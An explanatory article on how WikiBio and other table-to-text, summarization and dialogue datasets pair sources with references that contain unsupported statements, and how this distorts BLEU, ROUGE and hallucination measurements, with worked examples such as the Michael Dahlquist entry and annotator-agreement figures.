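# Non-attributable statements in WikiBio and other reference-based text generation datasets, and how they distort factuality measurement

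## WikiBio, reference texts and what it means for a statement to be attributable

Table-to-text generation turns structured data, such as a table of facts about a person, into readable prose. Researchers train systems on large collections of tables, each paired with a human-written text, and usually judge a system by how closely its text resembles the human one. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) introduced one such collection, WikiBio, in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*. Each of its 728,321 items pairs a Wikipedia infobox (the panel of facts beside a biography) with the first sentence of the same article.

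In many of these items, the sentence contains information that nobody could learn from the infobox. A statement is non-attributable, or unsupported, if the available evidence neither states nor implies it, even though it may be true. Because WikiBio treats the human sentence as the right answer, a system can lose points for leaving out a fact it had no way of knowing. Similarly, when a language model writes a biography from memory, a grader who checks it against Wikipedia may count a true sentence as an error because the article omits that fact.

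### One item from WikiBio

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the entry for the American drummer Michael Dahlquist. The infobox lists his birth (December 22, 1965, in Seattle, Washington), death (July 14, 2005, in Skokie, Illinois), occupation (drummer) and instrument (drums). The Wikipedia sentence gives the two dates and adds that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". He did play in Silkworm, but the band is not in the infobox.

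The infobox is the source, the input that a system has to describe. The Wikipedia sentence is the reference, the human-written text that the dataset treats as the right answer. The text a system writes is its output. Breaking these texts into claims, single pieces of information that can be checked separately, makes them easier to compare. The Dahlquist reference contains five claims: his date of birth, his date of death, that he was a drummer, that he played in Silkworm, and that Silkworm was a Seattle band. The infobox supports the first three but not the last two. Matching words is a poor substitute for checking claims, because "Seattle" does occur in the infobox, but as Dahlquist's birthplace. The reference also omits some information in the infobox, including his places of birth and death.

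### The two jobs of a reference

The first job of a reference is to serve as a training target. The model that Lebret and colleagues built writes a sentence one word at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the preceding words and the table. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity small (here in slightly simplified notation):

L(s) = − Σₜ log P(wₜ | cₜ, table)

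Here s is the reference sentence, wₜ is its t-th word and cₜ stands for the words just before it. Each word adds a penalty, which is larger when the model gave the word a lower probability. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of one half adds 0.69, and a word given one in a hundred adds 4.6. The formula treats "drummer", which the infobox supports, the same way as "band", which it does not. It also takes no account of how important a mistake is. As Lebret and colleagues pointed out, a wrong nationality or occupation counts for no more than a wrong determiner, such as "a" in place of "the".

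The second use of the reference is to evaluate the system's output. A program compares the two, most often using BLEU or ROUGE. BLEU is based on the share of the output's word sequences, of one to four words, that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE, introduced in the paper *ROUGE* (2004), counts the word sequences and word pairs that the output shares with a human-written text, with the emphasis on how much of the human text the output recovers.

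Lebret and colleagues used both. Their best model scored 34.7 BLEU, and a baseline that filled in learned templates scored 19.8. They also stopped training when BLEU no longer improved on 1,000 held-out sentences, so the references affected which version of the model they kept. They ended by asking for a way to evaluate factual accuracy beyond these scores.

Scores of this kind are cheap substitutes for human judgment, and researchers test them by computing how well they correlate with it. People rate the outputs of several systems, and the measure is used to score the same systems. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 if the systems that people prefer also get higher scores, close to 0 if ratings and scores are mostly unrelated, and negative if the systems that people like less tend to get higher scores. A good correlation depends on the reference being the ideal text for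 the system to produce, an assumption that Dhingra and colleagues spelled out. The reference for Dahlquist is clearly not ideal, at least for a system that sees only the infobox.

### Supported, contradicted or neither

A table or text supports a claim if a reader can reasonably infer the claim from it. This relation is called entailment, and it is looser than logical proof. The dates in the Dahlquist infobox entail that he was alive in 2000. Most readers would also infer that he played in front of other people, although listing "drummer" under "occupation" does not strictly prove it.

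*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) turns the idea into a test that can be applied to any source. A statement s is attributable to a piece of evidence P if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s" with whatever level of confidence the evaluator has chosen. For example, "According to the infobox, Michael Dahlquist was a drummer" passes, but "According to the infobox, Michael Dahlquist played in Silkworm" fails because the infobox doesn't mention the band, even if the listener knows he played in it.

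The test only works on statements that make sense on their own. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a system replies "he was 25 years old" in a conversation about George Harrison. Before checking the reply, a rater has to expand it into the full claim that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) supports this claim, even though it does not state his age at the release.

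Other inferences also require background knowledge. To get the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy from the lengths of three films, a reader must add them up and know that those films make up the trilogy. People differ in what they know, so some cases are open to dispute. For example, Dhingra and colleagues' raters sometimes disagreed about what they could infer from a WikiBio table.

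A claim that lacks support may conflict with the evidence, or the evidence may simply have no bearing on it. Work on entailment has long kept these cases apart: *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) presented a collection of sentence pairs with the labels entailment, contradiction and independence. Applied to Dahlquist, the three relations look like this:

| Claim about Dahlquist | Relation to the infobox | True? |
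|---|---|---|
| He was a drummer | Supported | Yes |
| He died in Seattle | Contradicted | No |
| He played in Silkworm | Neither | Yes |
| He played in the Grateful Dead | Neither | No |

The Grateful Dead claim, from an output that Dhingra and colleagues made up for their example, is false, while the claim about Silkworm is true. Both have the same relation to the infobox, so a claim labeled "Neither" can be true or false. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) make the same point in logical terms in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They note that "unsupported" is a strictly weaker condition than "contradicted", and that whether a claim is true is a separate matter.

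Evidence that supports or contradicts a claim shows whether the claim is true only if the evidence itself is correct. In the WikiBio entry for Frederick Parker-Rhodes, an English linguist and mycologist, the infobox and the reference disagree about his dates of birth and death. The reference gives 21 March 1914 and 21 November 1987, while models that copied the infobox wrote 21 November 1914 and 2 March 1987. Lebret and colleagues suspected that a Wikipedia contributor had edited one place and forgotten the other. At least one of the two texts must be wrong, so a claim fully supported by one of them could still be false.

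### Faithfulness, factual correctness and hallucination

An output is faithful to a text if that text supports every claim in it. It is factually correct if none of its claims is false, whether or not the text supports them. A system that sees only the infobox is unfaithful when it writes that Dahlquist played in Silkworm, even though the claim is true. One that copies a wrong date from its table is faithful but incorrect. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) keep the two notions separate in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, but note that some earlier work took the source as the standard of fact, which makes them identical.

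The word "hallucination" has referred both to text that its source doesn't support and to text that is factually wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term's use in the field to machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. It then spread to summaries and table descriptions that went beyond their source. As language models began to answer questions without any source, the word increasingly came to mean factually wrong content.

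Liu and colleagues give an example in which the two senses conflict. A model reads a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address but, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher working on general question answering might call it correct.

Hallucinations in the older, source-based sense are usually divided into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied this division to one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the article, and extrinsic if it adds material that a reader could not infer from the article. In Ji and colleagues' version, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts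 the source, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, that hallucination is extrinsic.

The two definitions differ slightly. One system described the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate", which Maynez and colleagues classed as intrinsic because it recombined words from the article. The article neither confirmed nor contradicted the description, so it looks extrinsic under the later definition.

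An extrinsic hallucination can be true. One system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues favored such additions when they were accurate and improved the summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they examined were wrong. Treating every unsupported statement as an error therefore did little harm at the time, but it now does much more. Valjakka and colleagues, working with question answering in 2026, found that labeling methods close to this rule err mostly by flagging correct answers.

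More recently, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) again redefined the terms, calling a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. It treats factual correctness as a separate problem. By these definitions, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is only out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics.

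If a system that sees only Dahlquist's infobox adds Silkworm to its output, the addition is extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definition. It seems to be intrinsic by Bang and colleagues' newer definition, which covers statements that the input does not support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the newer definitions, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) still finds no consensus on what "hallucination" means. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the raters checked the output against, and whether they were looking for unsupported statements or false ones.

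### Two mismatches

Silkworm is an example of a reference that contains information missing from its source. Dhingra and colleagues call such references divergent, and they found extra information in 62% of the WikiBio references they had people check. This matters most when a system has to describe a table, because the reference then includes facts the system does not have, which affects both training and scoring.

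The other mismatch arises when an output contains more than the reference. Suppose someone asks a language model for a biography of Michael Dahlquist, and the model writes that his brother, G. Stuart Dahlquist, later formed the band Dama/Libra with Joel RL Phelps, a founder of Silkworm. This is true, but a grader with only the Wikipedia article on Michael Dahlquist as evidence will find no support for it, because the article does not mention the brother's band. Here the model has no input table, and the Wikipedia text is used only to check the output. No such text contains every true fact about a person.

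This second mismatch can occur with tables too. Another of Dhingra and colleagues' made-up outputs describes Dahlquist as a drummer from Seattle, Washington. The infobox supports that, but the reference leaves out his birthplace, so BLEU and ROUGE give the output no credit for including it. An evaluator can confirm the addition from the infobox, but would have to look for more evidence if the biography were written from memory.

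Suppose a model's biography contains 20 claims, of which 18 are true, and the reference text supports 15 of the true claims and neither of the false ones. Factual precision, the share of all claims that the reference text supports, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Coverage, the share of true claims that the reference text supports, is 15 out of 18, or about 83%. If the grader treats every unsupported claim as a hallucination, three of the five claims it flags are false positives, meaning true claims counted as errors. A second model with 15 supported claims and five false ones would also have a precision of 75%, even though it made five false claims rather than two.

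## How WikiBio's references came to say more than its tables

Lebret, Grangier and Auli built WikiBio from existing Wikipedia articles, without asking anyone to describe a table. According to *wikipedia biography dataset*, the notes to the released files, they took the articles listed by WikiProject Biography, a group of volunteer editors, from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 September 2015. Whenever an article had an infobox, a program saved the infobox and the opening paragraph as a pair. The resulting 728,321 pairs have a vocabulary of more than 400,000 words. Earlier collections, such as one of weather forecasts, had at most a few tens of thousands of records and used about 350 different words.

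Each infobox became a list of field names and values. In the entry for Michael III of Alexandria, for example, the field "type" has the value "pope", and the field "image" is empty. The released files contain the whole opening paragraph, but Lebret and colleagues used only its first sentence as the reference, and later work has usually done the same. They randomly split the pairs into 80% for training (about 583,000) and 10% each for validation and testing (about 73,000 each). Because the split was random, the test references have the same flaws as the training references, in about the same proportions.

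The sizes below are in tokens, meaning words, numbers and punctuation marks, except in the last row.

| | Average | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the reference | 26.1 | 13 | 46 |
| Tokens in the infobox | 53.1 | 20 | 108 |
| Reference tokens that also occur in the infobox | 9.5 | 3 | 19 |
| Fields in the infobox | 19.7 | 9 | 36 |

On average, only 36% of the tokens in a reference also occur in the infobox. The other 64% include words such as "was" and "a", as well as rewordings of table entries, so not all of them are unsupported. For instance, the reference for Frederick Parker-Rhodes calls him a linguist, and his infobox contains "linguistics".

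### Why the sentence and the infobox differ

Wikipedia editors write a biography's opening sentence to tell readers who the person is and why they matter. *Analysing Data-To-Text Generation Benchmarks* (Perez-Beltrachini and Gardent, 2017) describes its typical form as a name, the dates of birth and death, and then "was" with a description of any complexity. An infobox is more like a form, with fields that depend on the person's occupation. A golfer's has rows for tournament results, and a track cyclist's has rows for discipline and teams. Editors can leave rows out, and they can revise the sentence without updating the infobox.

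*Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2018) concluded that texts that originate separately from their data in this way will unavoidably contain passages that match nothing in the data. The WikiBio procedure had no step for finding such passages. It only required the sentence and the infobox to come from the same article, and Perez-Beltrachini and Gardent pointed out that nobody checked whether their content matched. Lebret and colleagues acknowledged that their data were imperfect when they noticed the conflicting dates for Parker-Rhodes, but they did not estimate how many items had problems.

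WikiBio's creators could instead have paid people to write sentences from the tables. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that such sentences stay close to the data but often lack variety, while existing text is more varied but often contains information that cannot be inferred from the source. It classifies WikiBio's references as "noisy". Automatic pairing is also easy to repeat in other languages. *Generating Descriptions from Structured Data Using a Bifocal Attention Mechanism* (2018) used the same procedure to create collections of 170,000 French and 50,000 German biographies.

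### How many references are divergent

In an early manual check, Perez-Beltrachini and Gardent had two annotators independently compare 50 infoboxes with their references, all from a subset of 615 biographies of astronauts. In 70% of the pairs, the reference both added and omitted information, and in the other 30% it only omitted some. Later papers, including Filippova's *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020), cite this result as though it covered all of WikiBio, although the sample included only astronauts.

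Dhingra and colleagues used a broader sample. Three crowdworkers judged whether each reference mentioned only information that a reader could infer from its infobox. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained extra information. The pairs apparently came from the 1,100 validation tables in their wider study of metrics, which would make the sampling error about three percentage points either way.

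The 62% is the share of references, not claims, that are divergent. A reference counts as divergent if it contains even one claim that the infobox doesn't support.

Disagreement among the workers is a more serious source of uncertainty than sampling. Dhingra and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30. This statistic compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

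Here P is the probability that two raters of the same item chose the same label, averaged over all items. Pₑ is what that probability would be if the raters had picked labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose the individual votes split roughly 38 to 62, like the final labels. Chance agreement is then 0.38² + 0.62², or about 0.53, and a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to an observed agreement (P) of about 0.67. Two workers would agree on about two-thirds of the references. With three workers, a unanimous vote counts as full agreement, while a two-to-one vote counts as one-third because only one of the three pairs of workers agrees. For the average to be 0.67, about half of the votes must have been unanimous and about half two to one.

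This means that one worker's change of mind could have reversed the label of about half of the references. The overall figure of 62% is more reliable than the individual labels because careless mistakes in both directions partly cancel out. Differences in standards don't, however. The figure would have been higher if workers had been told to accept only what the infobox states outright, and lower if they had been told to accept any plausible guess. The result is good evidence that divergence is common in WikiBio, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the share is closer to 55% or 70%.

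Dhingra and colleagues described their kappa as "fair" agreement, and traced some of the disagreement to what workers thought they could reasonably infer. Annotators seem to agree more when they judge what a table contains rather than what follows from it, though the tasks studied differ too much for a strict comparison. Perez-Beltrachini and Gardent, who asked whether information was present in the data, obtained kappas between 0.566 and 0.691 on the datasets they examined. When Parikh and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the table cells that supported a sentence, kappa was 0.856, which is "almost perfect" on a common scale.

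Filippova gives examples of borderline inferences. If a table lists Paris as someone's place of birth, the person is probably French, but exceptions are possible. If it lists the position "midfielder" and the club Juventus, the person is a soccer player, although the table does not say so. Her raters could judge generated sentences "faithful", "mostly faithful" or "not faithful", and they often used the middle option for such cases. Counting "mostly faithful" sentences as faithful raised the scores of the five systems she tested by 6 to 24 percentage points. Dhingra and colleagues' workers had no middle option, so they had to label each borderline reference one way or the other.

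*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) measures divergence another way, by counting words. Its program scores the names, adjectives and numbers in a reference. A word gets the full score if it occurs in the infobox. Otherwise its score depends on how often it accompanies the same table entries elsewhere in WikiBio. The program averages the scores within each statement and labels the whole statement unsupported if the average is too low. It flagged 23.82% of all reference tokens.

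That figure is probably too low. In a set of 300 human-labeled sentences, people had also marked about 81% of the words the program flagged, but the program found only about 60% of the words people had marked. Even so, the figure is consistent with the 62%, because many references contain something unsupported but most of their words are unobjectionable.

### What the extra information consists of

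Much of it is ordinary biographical fact that happens to be missing from the infobox. Rebuffel and colleagues print several such items:

| Person | Some of what the infobox contains | What the reference adds |
|---|---|---|
| Kian Emadi, cyclist | Full name, discipline, professional years, team | Date of birth, British nationality |
| Ryan Moore, golfer | Wife, child, college, tournament results | Middle name, date of birth, American nationality |
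| Patricia Flores Fuentes, politician | Date and place of birth, occupation, nationality | Affiliation with the National Action Party |

A system cannot work out Emadi's birthday or Flores Fuentes's party from these tables. Moore's nationality is less clear-cut. His infobox lists the college UNLV and the PGA Tour, which make "American" a good guess, but foreign golfers also attend American colleges and play on the tour.

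Other references depend on inferences of this kind. One describes Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager. His infobox has no occupation field, but Filippova points out that a reader can infer both jobs from the names of his clubs and a field for his years as a manager. The infobox does not mention "Yugoslav", so that word requires a further guess. The reference for the actor Zack Lee adds that he is "of british descent". His infobox gives his nationality as Indonesian and his birthplace as Liverpool, which makes British descent more likely but does not establish it.

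No infobox has a row for evaluative phrases. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata use the opening section of the article on the filmmaker Robert Flaherty as an example. It says that "nothing in his later life fully equalled its success", referring to his film *Nanook of the North*, and that people consider him the "father" of the documentary. Adding missing dates and places to the infobox would not support either statement. Both come after the first sentence, so a one-sentence reference would not include them. But the first sentence credits Flaherty with the first commercially successful feature-length documentary, which is partly a judgment about what counts as success.

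Finally, some references contradict the data, as Parker-Rhodes's does. Chisholm, Radford and Hachey (2017) found the same problem in *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata*, which paired Wikipedia's first sentences with facts from its companion database, Wikidata. Wikidata gave squash player Mathias Tuomi's birth date as 3 September 1985, while the Wikipedia sentence gave 30 September.

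How often each kind occurs is unclear. Dhingra and colleagues collected one yes-or-no label for each reference, so their 62% cannot be broken down into missing facts, doubtful inferences, opinions and contradictions.

### Matching words to facts

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata studied the mismatch within each text. Their new version of WikiBio replaced single sentences with opening sections of up to 12 sentences, and took its facts from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia. After they removed items with few facts or very short texts, about 214,000 remained. The average training text had 74 tokens and came with 15 facts.

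Their goal was alignment, which means linking each word to the fact it expresses. In the Flaherty text, "married to Frances H. Flaherty" aligns with the infobox entry for his spouse, even though the entry calls her Frances Johnson Hubbard. Nothing in the infobox aligns with "from 1914", which gives the start of the marriage, or with the information about her Academy Award nomination.

Two annotators linked the words of 132 sentences to facts by hand. Their links agreed with an F-score of 0.72, where 1 means identical links. The researchers also trained a program without any hand-made links, teaching it to rate a sentence as more similar to its own facts than to those of another item. They then used the similarity between individual words and facts to estimate which words belonged to which facts. The program reached an F-score of only 0.36 against the human links, so it was a much less reliable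 guide to unsupported words than a human annotator.

To get cleaner references, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata asked crowdworkers to revise 200 opening sections from the test set. The workers deleted anything the infobox did not support and rewrote the rest as well-formed text. A standard neural system scored 13.46 BLEU against the original texts and 35.89 against the revised ones. A template system, which put each fact into a fixed sentence, rose only from 5.47 to 6.43.

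The neural system also scored low against the originals because it wrote much shorter texts than Wikipedia's editors, and BLEU penalizes short outputs. Shortening the references would therefore have raised its score even if the removed content had been supported. The revision was not entirely thorough either, since one revised text still includes the patronymic of the Russian footballer Kirill Andreyevich Moryganov, which is not in the list of facts the researchers print for him.

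### What the references leave out

References also omit much of what their infoboxes contain. An average reference shares 9.5 tokens with its infobox, less than a fifth of the infobox's 53.1 tokens. Dhingra and colleagues calculated, for each field, what share of the words in its value also appeared in the reference in the same order, and then averaged over the fields. Their figures imply an average of about 0.4 for WikiBio. This is higher than the share of tokens partly because a short field, such as a name, counts as much as a long one.

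To study which facts editors choose to include, Chisholm and colleagues annotated Wikipedia sentences about 50 people by hand, using only the 15 most common kinds of Wikidata fact. The sentences expressed 61% of the available facts. They always included the name and usually included the occupation (90% of the time when Wikidata had it), date of birth (84%), citizenship (81%) and date of death (80%). Place of birth appeared in only 33% of cases, education in 14% and sports team in 9%, while place of death never appeared. Of the facts the annotators found in the sentences, 81% agreed with Wikidata. Infoboxes contain many more kinds of field than these 15, so WikiBio references probably leave out a larger share of the available facts.

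Some omission is unavoidable, and even desirable, because a one-sentence biography that listed 20 fields would be hard to read. In *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020) note that choosing what to include is a normal part of most table-to-text tasks. But WikiBio contains only one editor's choice for each person, and other choices may be just as good. A reference can also both omit and add information. One example in the paper leaves out the battles and wars listed in the infobox and says that the subject "served as lieutenant", which the infobox does not mention.

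Dhingra and colleagues found that the references in the fully supported 38% tended to omit a lot of information from their tables. A sentence that makes few claims has fewer chances to include an unsupported one. Discarding the divergent references would therefore leave many that are incomplete.

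## Unsupported statements in other text generation datasets

WikiBio's references diverge from its tables because Wikipedia editors wrote them for readers of an encyclopedia. Datasets that use journalists' writing as references have the same problem. Researchers can avoid some of it by paying people to write references from the data, but those writers also add and omit information.

### References borrowed from journalists

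*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a dataset of about 4,900 reports on professional basketball games. Each report is paired with tables of team and player statistics, which contain 628 entries on average. Sports journalists wrote the reports for fans of fantasy basketball, a game based on real players' statistics, so one might expect the reports to stay close to the numbers. Wiseman and colleagues also collected 10,900 reports by ordinary fans, but set them aside after every system did poorly on them. They suspected this was partly because the fans often wrote about things that weren't in the tables.

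The professional reports also contain unsupported statements. Wang (2020) observed in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* that about 40% of their content does not correspond directly to any table entry. For example, the tables for a report on a Houston Rockets win over the Denver Nuggets include the score and Dwight Howard's 26 points, but not the report's statements that Howard had missed 11 games with a knee injury and that the teams would meet again on Wednesday.

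Wang went through 30 reports by hand and sorted 157 sentences with unsupported content by type. Of these, 44% concerned the past, such as a recent run of wins or a career high, and 21% concerned the team's schedule. Events during the game, such as a winning shot with one second left, and judgments, such as that one player had carried the team, each made up 15%. The remaining 6% combined the statistics of several players.

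A reader can add up two players' points, so at least some sentences in the last group pass the "According to P, s" test. Wang's standard is stricter because it requires a directly matching entry, but excluding the whole group would only lower the 40% to about 38%. The hand count of about five sentences per report, out of an average of 14, is also consistent with the overall figure.

Wiseman and colleagues had earlier asked crowdworkers to count how many facts in a sentence the tables supported and how many they contradicted. The journalists' sentences averaged 2.04 supported facts and 0.70 contradicted ones. The workers had no category for facts that the tables did not cover, so the study gives no rate of unsupported statements. Some workers may have counted such facts as contradicted, which would help explain why professional reports appeared to contain so many errors.

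XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues studied, contains 226,711 pairs in which the reference is an article's opening sentence and the source is the rest of the article. A journalist who states a fact in the opening sentence doesn't need to repeat it later, so separating that sentence from the rest can leave the fact unsupported. For example, the reference for the article about Zac Goldsmith includes the year 2016, which does not appear in the source.

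Three trained annotators read 500 of these references and marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. In 76.9% of the references, all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Information absent from the article appeared in 73.1% of the references and misrepresentations of the article in 7.4%, with some references containing both. The marked stretches averaged about seven words.

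The annotators' kappa for individual words was 0.71, much higher than the 0.30 for WikiBio, perhaps because they had practiced in two pilot rounds. The annotators did not check whether the additions were true. Maynez and colleagues presumed that what the journalists wrote was correct.

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that concerns about the reference summaries in two news datasets, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, led several groups to have people compare generated summaries with the source article. This way, the groups didn't have to assume that the reference was perfect.

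### References written for the dataset

The E2E dataset consists of short restaurant descriptions that crowdworkers wrote from lists of attributes. One list describes Cotto, a coffee shop by the river that serves English food for less than £20, has a low customer rating and is near The Portland Arms. One worker left out the price and wrote that Cotto was in the city center.

Such mistakes are common. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, report that up to 40% of the E2E data contains added or omitted information, a figure that goes back to a manual check by the dataset's creators. They also wrote a program that looks for each attribute in the text and computes a slot error rate ("slot" is another word for attribute):

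SER = (added + missing + wrong) / number of attributes in the list

The average for the whole dataset was 16.4%. Both figures include omissions, but leaving out the price, for example, doesn't add an unsupported statement. The share of references that add something must therefore be lower than 40%, though the exact share can't be determined from these figures.

Writers have more freedom in conversation. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one crowdworker (the seeker) wants to learn about a topic, and another (the wizard) replies with the help of a passage from Wikipedia, typically a single sentence. The passage is the source, and the wizard's reply is the reference. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), two linguists compared 200 replies with their passages and found that 19.7% were entirely unsupported and 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported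 content, so 62% contained at least some unsupported content.

Four crowdworkers then judged 4,000 replies, and the share rose to 74.4%. The sampling error for 200 replies is about seven percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The linguists agreed with each other more closely than the crowdworkers did (a kappa of 0.89 against 0.75), and the two groups may have treated borderline replies differently.

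These rates include opinions, feelings and personal experiences. In one conversation, the seeker asks whether the wizard surfs, and the passage defines surfing. The wizard replies "I absolutely love to surf", which no encyclopedia passage could support. About half of the unsupported content was personal, so a count limited to factual claims would be much lower. Dziri and colleagues found similar overall rates in two other conversation datasets, CMU-DoG (66.5%) and Topical-Chat (63.9%).

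WebNLG is the usual contrast to these datasets. Its creators took small sets of facts from DBpedia and had people write texts that describe them. One set contains two facts, that Abilene Regional Airport serves Abilene, Texas, and that Abilene is part of Texas. *Denoising Pre-Training and Data Augmentation Strategies for Enhanced RDF Verbalization with Transformers* (2020) states that a text should contain the same level of information as the facts. The writer doesn't have to decide what to include and has little reason to look elsewhere for material.

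*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) calls WebNLG's references "fact-aligned", and Parikh and colleagues class them as "clean". Neither label is a measured error rate. Parikh and colleagues also class E2E as clean, despite the estimate of up to 40%.

People can make mistakes even when describing a single fact. For *Mind the Labels* (2022), 420 crowdworkers each wrote 20 single-fact sentences. A considerable portion contained typos, misunderstandings of the fact or extra information, and the researchers excluded the faulty ones from their experiments. WebNLG's references therefore probably contain some unsupported statements, but they should diverge much less than WikiBio's because their writers started from the facts. This makes WebNLG a useful control for testing measures designed to handle divergent references.

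### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Dataset | Who wrote the references | Who judged them | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotoWire | Sports journalists | Wang | Content with no directly matching table entry | About 40% |
| E2E | Crowdworkers | The dataset's creators | References that add or omit information | Up to 40% |
| E2E | Crowdworkers | Dušek and colleagues' program | Added, missing and wrong attributes, as a share of all attributes | 16.4% |
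| XSum | BBC journalists | Three trained annotators | References with any unsupported words | 76.9% of 500 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Crowdworkers | Two linguists | Replies with anything unsupported, including opinions | 62% of 200 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Crowdworkers | Four crowdworkers | Same as above | 74.4% of 4,000 |

It would be a mistake to conclude that XSum's references are nearly twice as bad as RotoWire's. The XSum figure is a share of whole references, and the RotoWire figure is a share of their content. A long text has more chances to include something unsupported. If each claim is unsupported with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that a reference with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

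1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has an 18% chance of being unsupported, a reference with five claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a reference with 20 claims has a 98% chance. Real claims are not independent, but length has a similar effect. Wang found about five sentences with unsupported content per RotoWire report, so nearly every report would probably count as divergent under the rule used for XSum, where any unsupported content makes a reference divergent.

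The annotators also followed different rules about what needs support. Dziri and colleagues' annotators counted opinions, E2E's creators counted omissions, and Wang counted sums that a reader could calculate from the table. Wizard of Wikipedia and WikiBio both have a rate of 62%, but the WikiBio figure comes from a majority vote. For XSum, a word counted only if all three annotators agreed on it, so a majority vote could not have lowered its rate of 76.9%.

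The size of the source also affects how many statements count as unsupported. A Wizard of Wikipedia passage has 27 words on average, while the source for an XSum reference is a whole article. When a wizard adds a well-known fact about the topic, the passage often doesn't support it, even if the next sentence of the same Wikipedia article does.

Two annotators can mark similar numbers of errors without marking the same ones. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts, and one found 176 while the other found 154. The F-score for agreement between their marks was only 0.20 under strict matching and 0.34 under looser matching. On a set of shorter texts, they marked 144 and 161 errors, with even lower agreement (0.11 and 0.28). Similar error rates in two studies therefore don't guarantee that the annotators used the same standard.

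### Changing the data to fit the text

Dušek and colleagues corrected E2E by editing its attribute lists and leaving the descriptions unchanged. Their program searched each description for wordings that express an attribute, then rewrote the list to match. In the Cotto example, it replaced "riverside" with "city centre" and deleted the price. Researchers couldn't edit a biography's table this freely, because its entries have to be true of a real person.

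Some of the new lists matched lists in the test set, so Dušek and colleagues removed the matching items from the training data, reducing it from 42,061 texts to 33,525. Texts that had shared a list now often had different ones, so the average number of references per list in the test set fell from 7.4 to 3.5. This left fewer acceptable wordings to compare an output with.

When the researchers checked 200 cleaned training items by hand, they found that the program had made at least one mistake of its own in 39 of them (19.5%). One worker had written that Cotto had "a price range of £20", where the original list had "less than £20". The program did not recognize the phrase as a price and deleted the price from the list, so a slightly inaccurate statement became an unsupported one. *E2E Refined Dataset* (2022) presented another revision.

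A less drastic approach is to add data. *WikiTableT* (Chen, Wiseman and Gimpel, 2020) pairs millions of Wikipedia article sections with tables and other information about them. The tables come from the section itself, the article's infobox and Wikidata, so a section has more potential support than a WikiBio sentence, which is paired only with an infobox.

This approach does not close the gap for every item, so the degree of support varies across the dataset. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) contrasts an item whose tables contain everything needed to write the text with a biography of a comic-book character, which leaves the writer much more freedom.

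### Changing the text to fit the data

Wang took the opposite approach with RotoWire-FG (for "fact grounding"), a filtered version of RotoWire. A program linked the numbers in each report to table entries. In "Channing Frye furnished 12 points", for example, it linked the 12 to Frye's entry for points. It kept a run of sentences about the same player or team if at least one number in the run matched the tables, and deleted the other runs. Wang also discarded reports that mentioned fewer than five table entries.

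He also added about 2,600 newer games and filled some gaps in the tables, for instance by adding up the points a team scored in different quarters. The resulting dataset has 7,500 reports, but filtering cut their average length from 334 words to 206, and from 14.0 sentences to 8.6. The deleted material included the injuries, winning streaks and upcoming games that make a report interesting to read.

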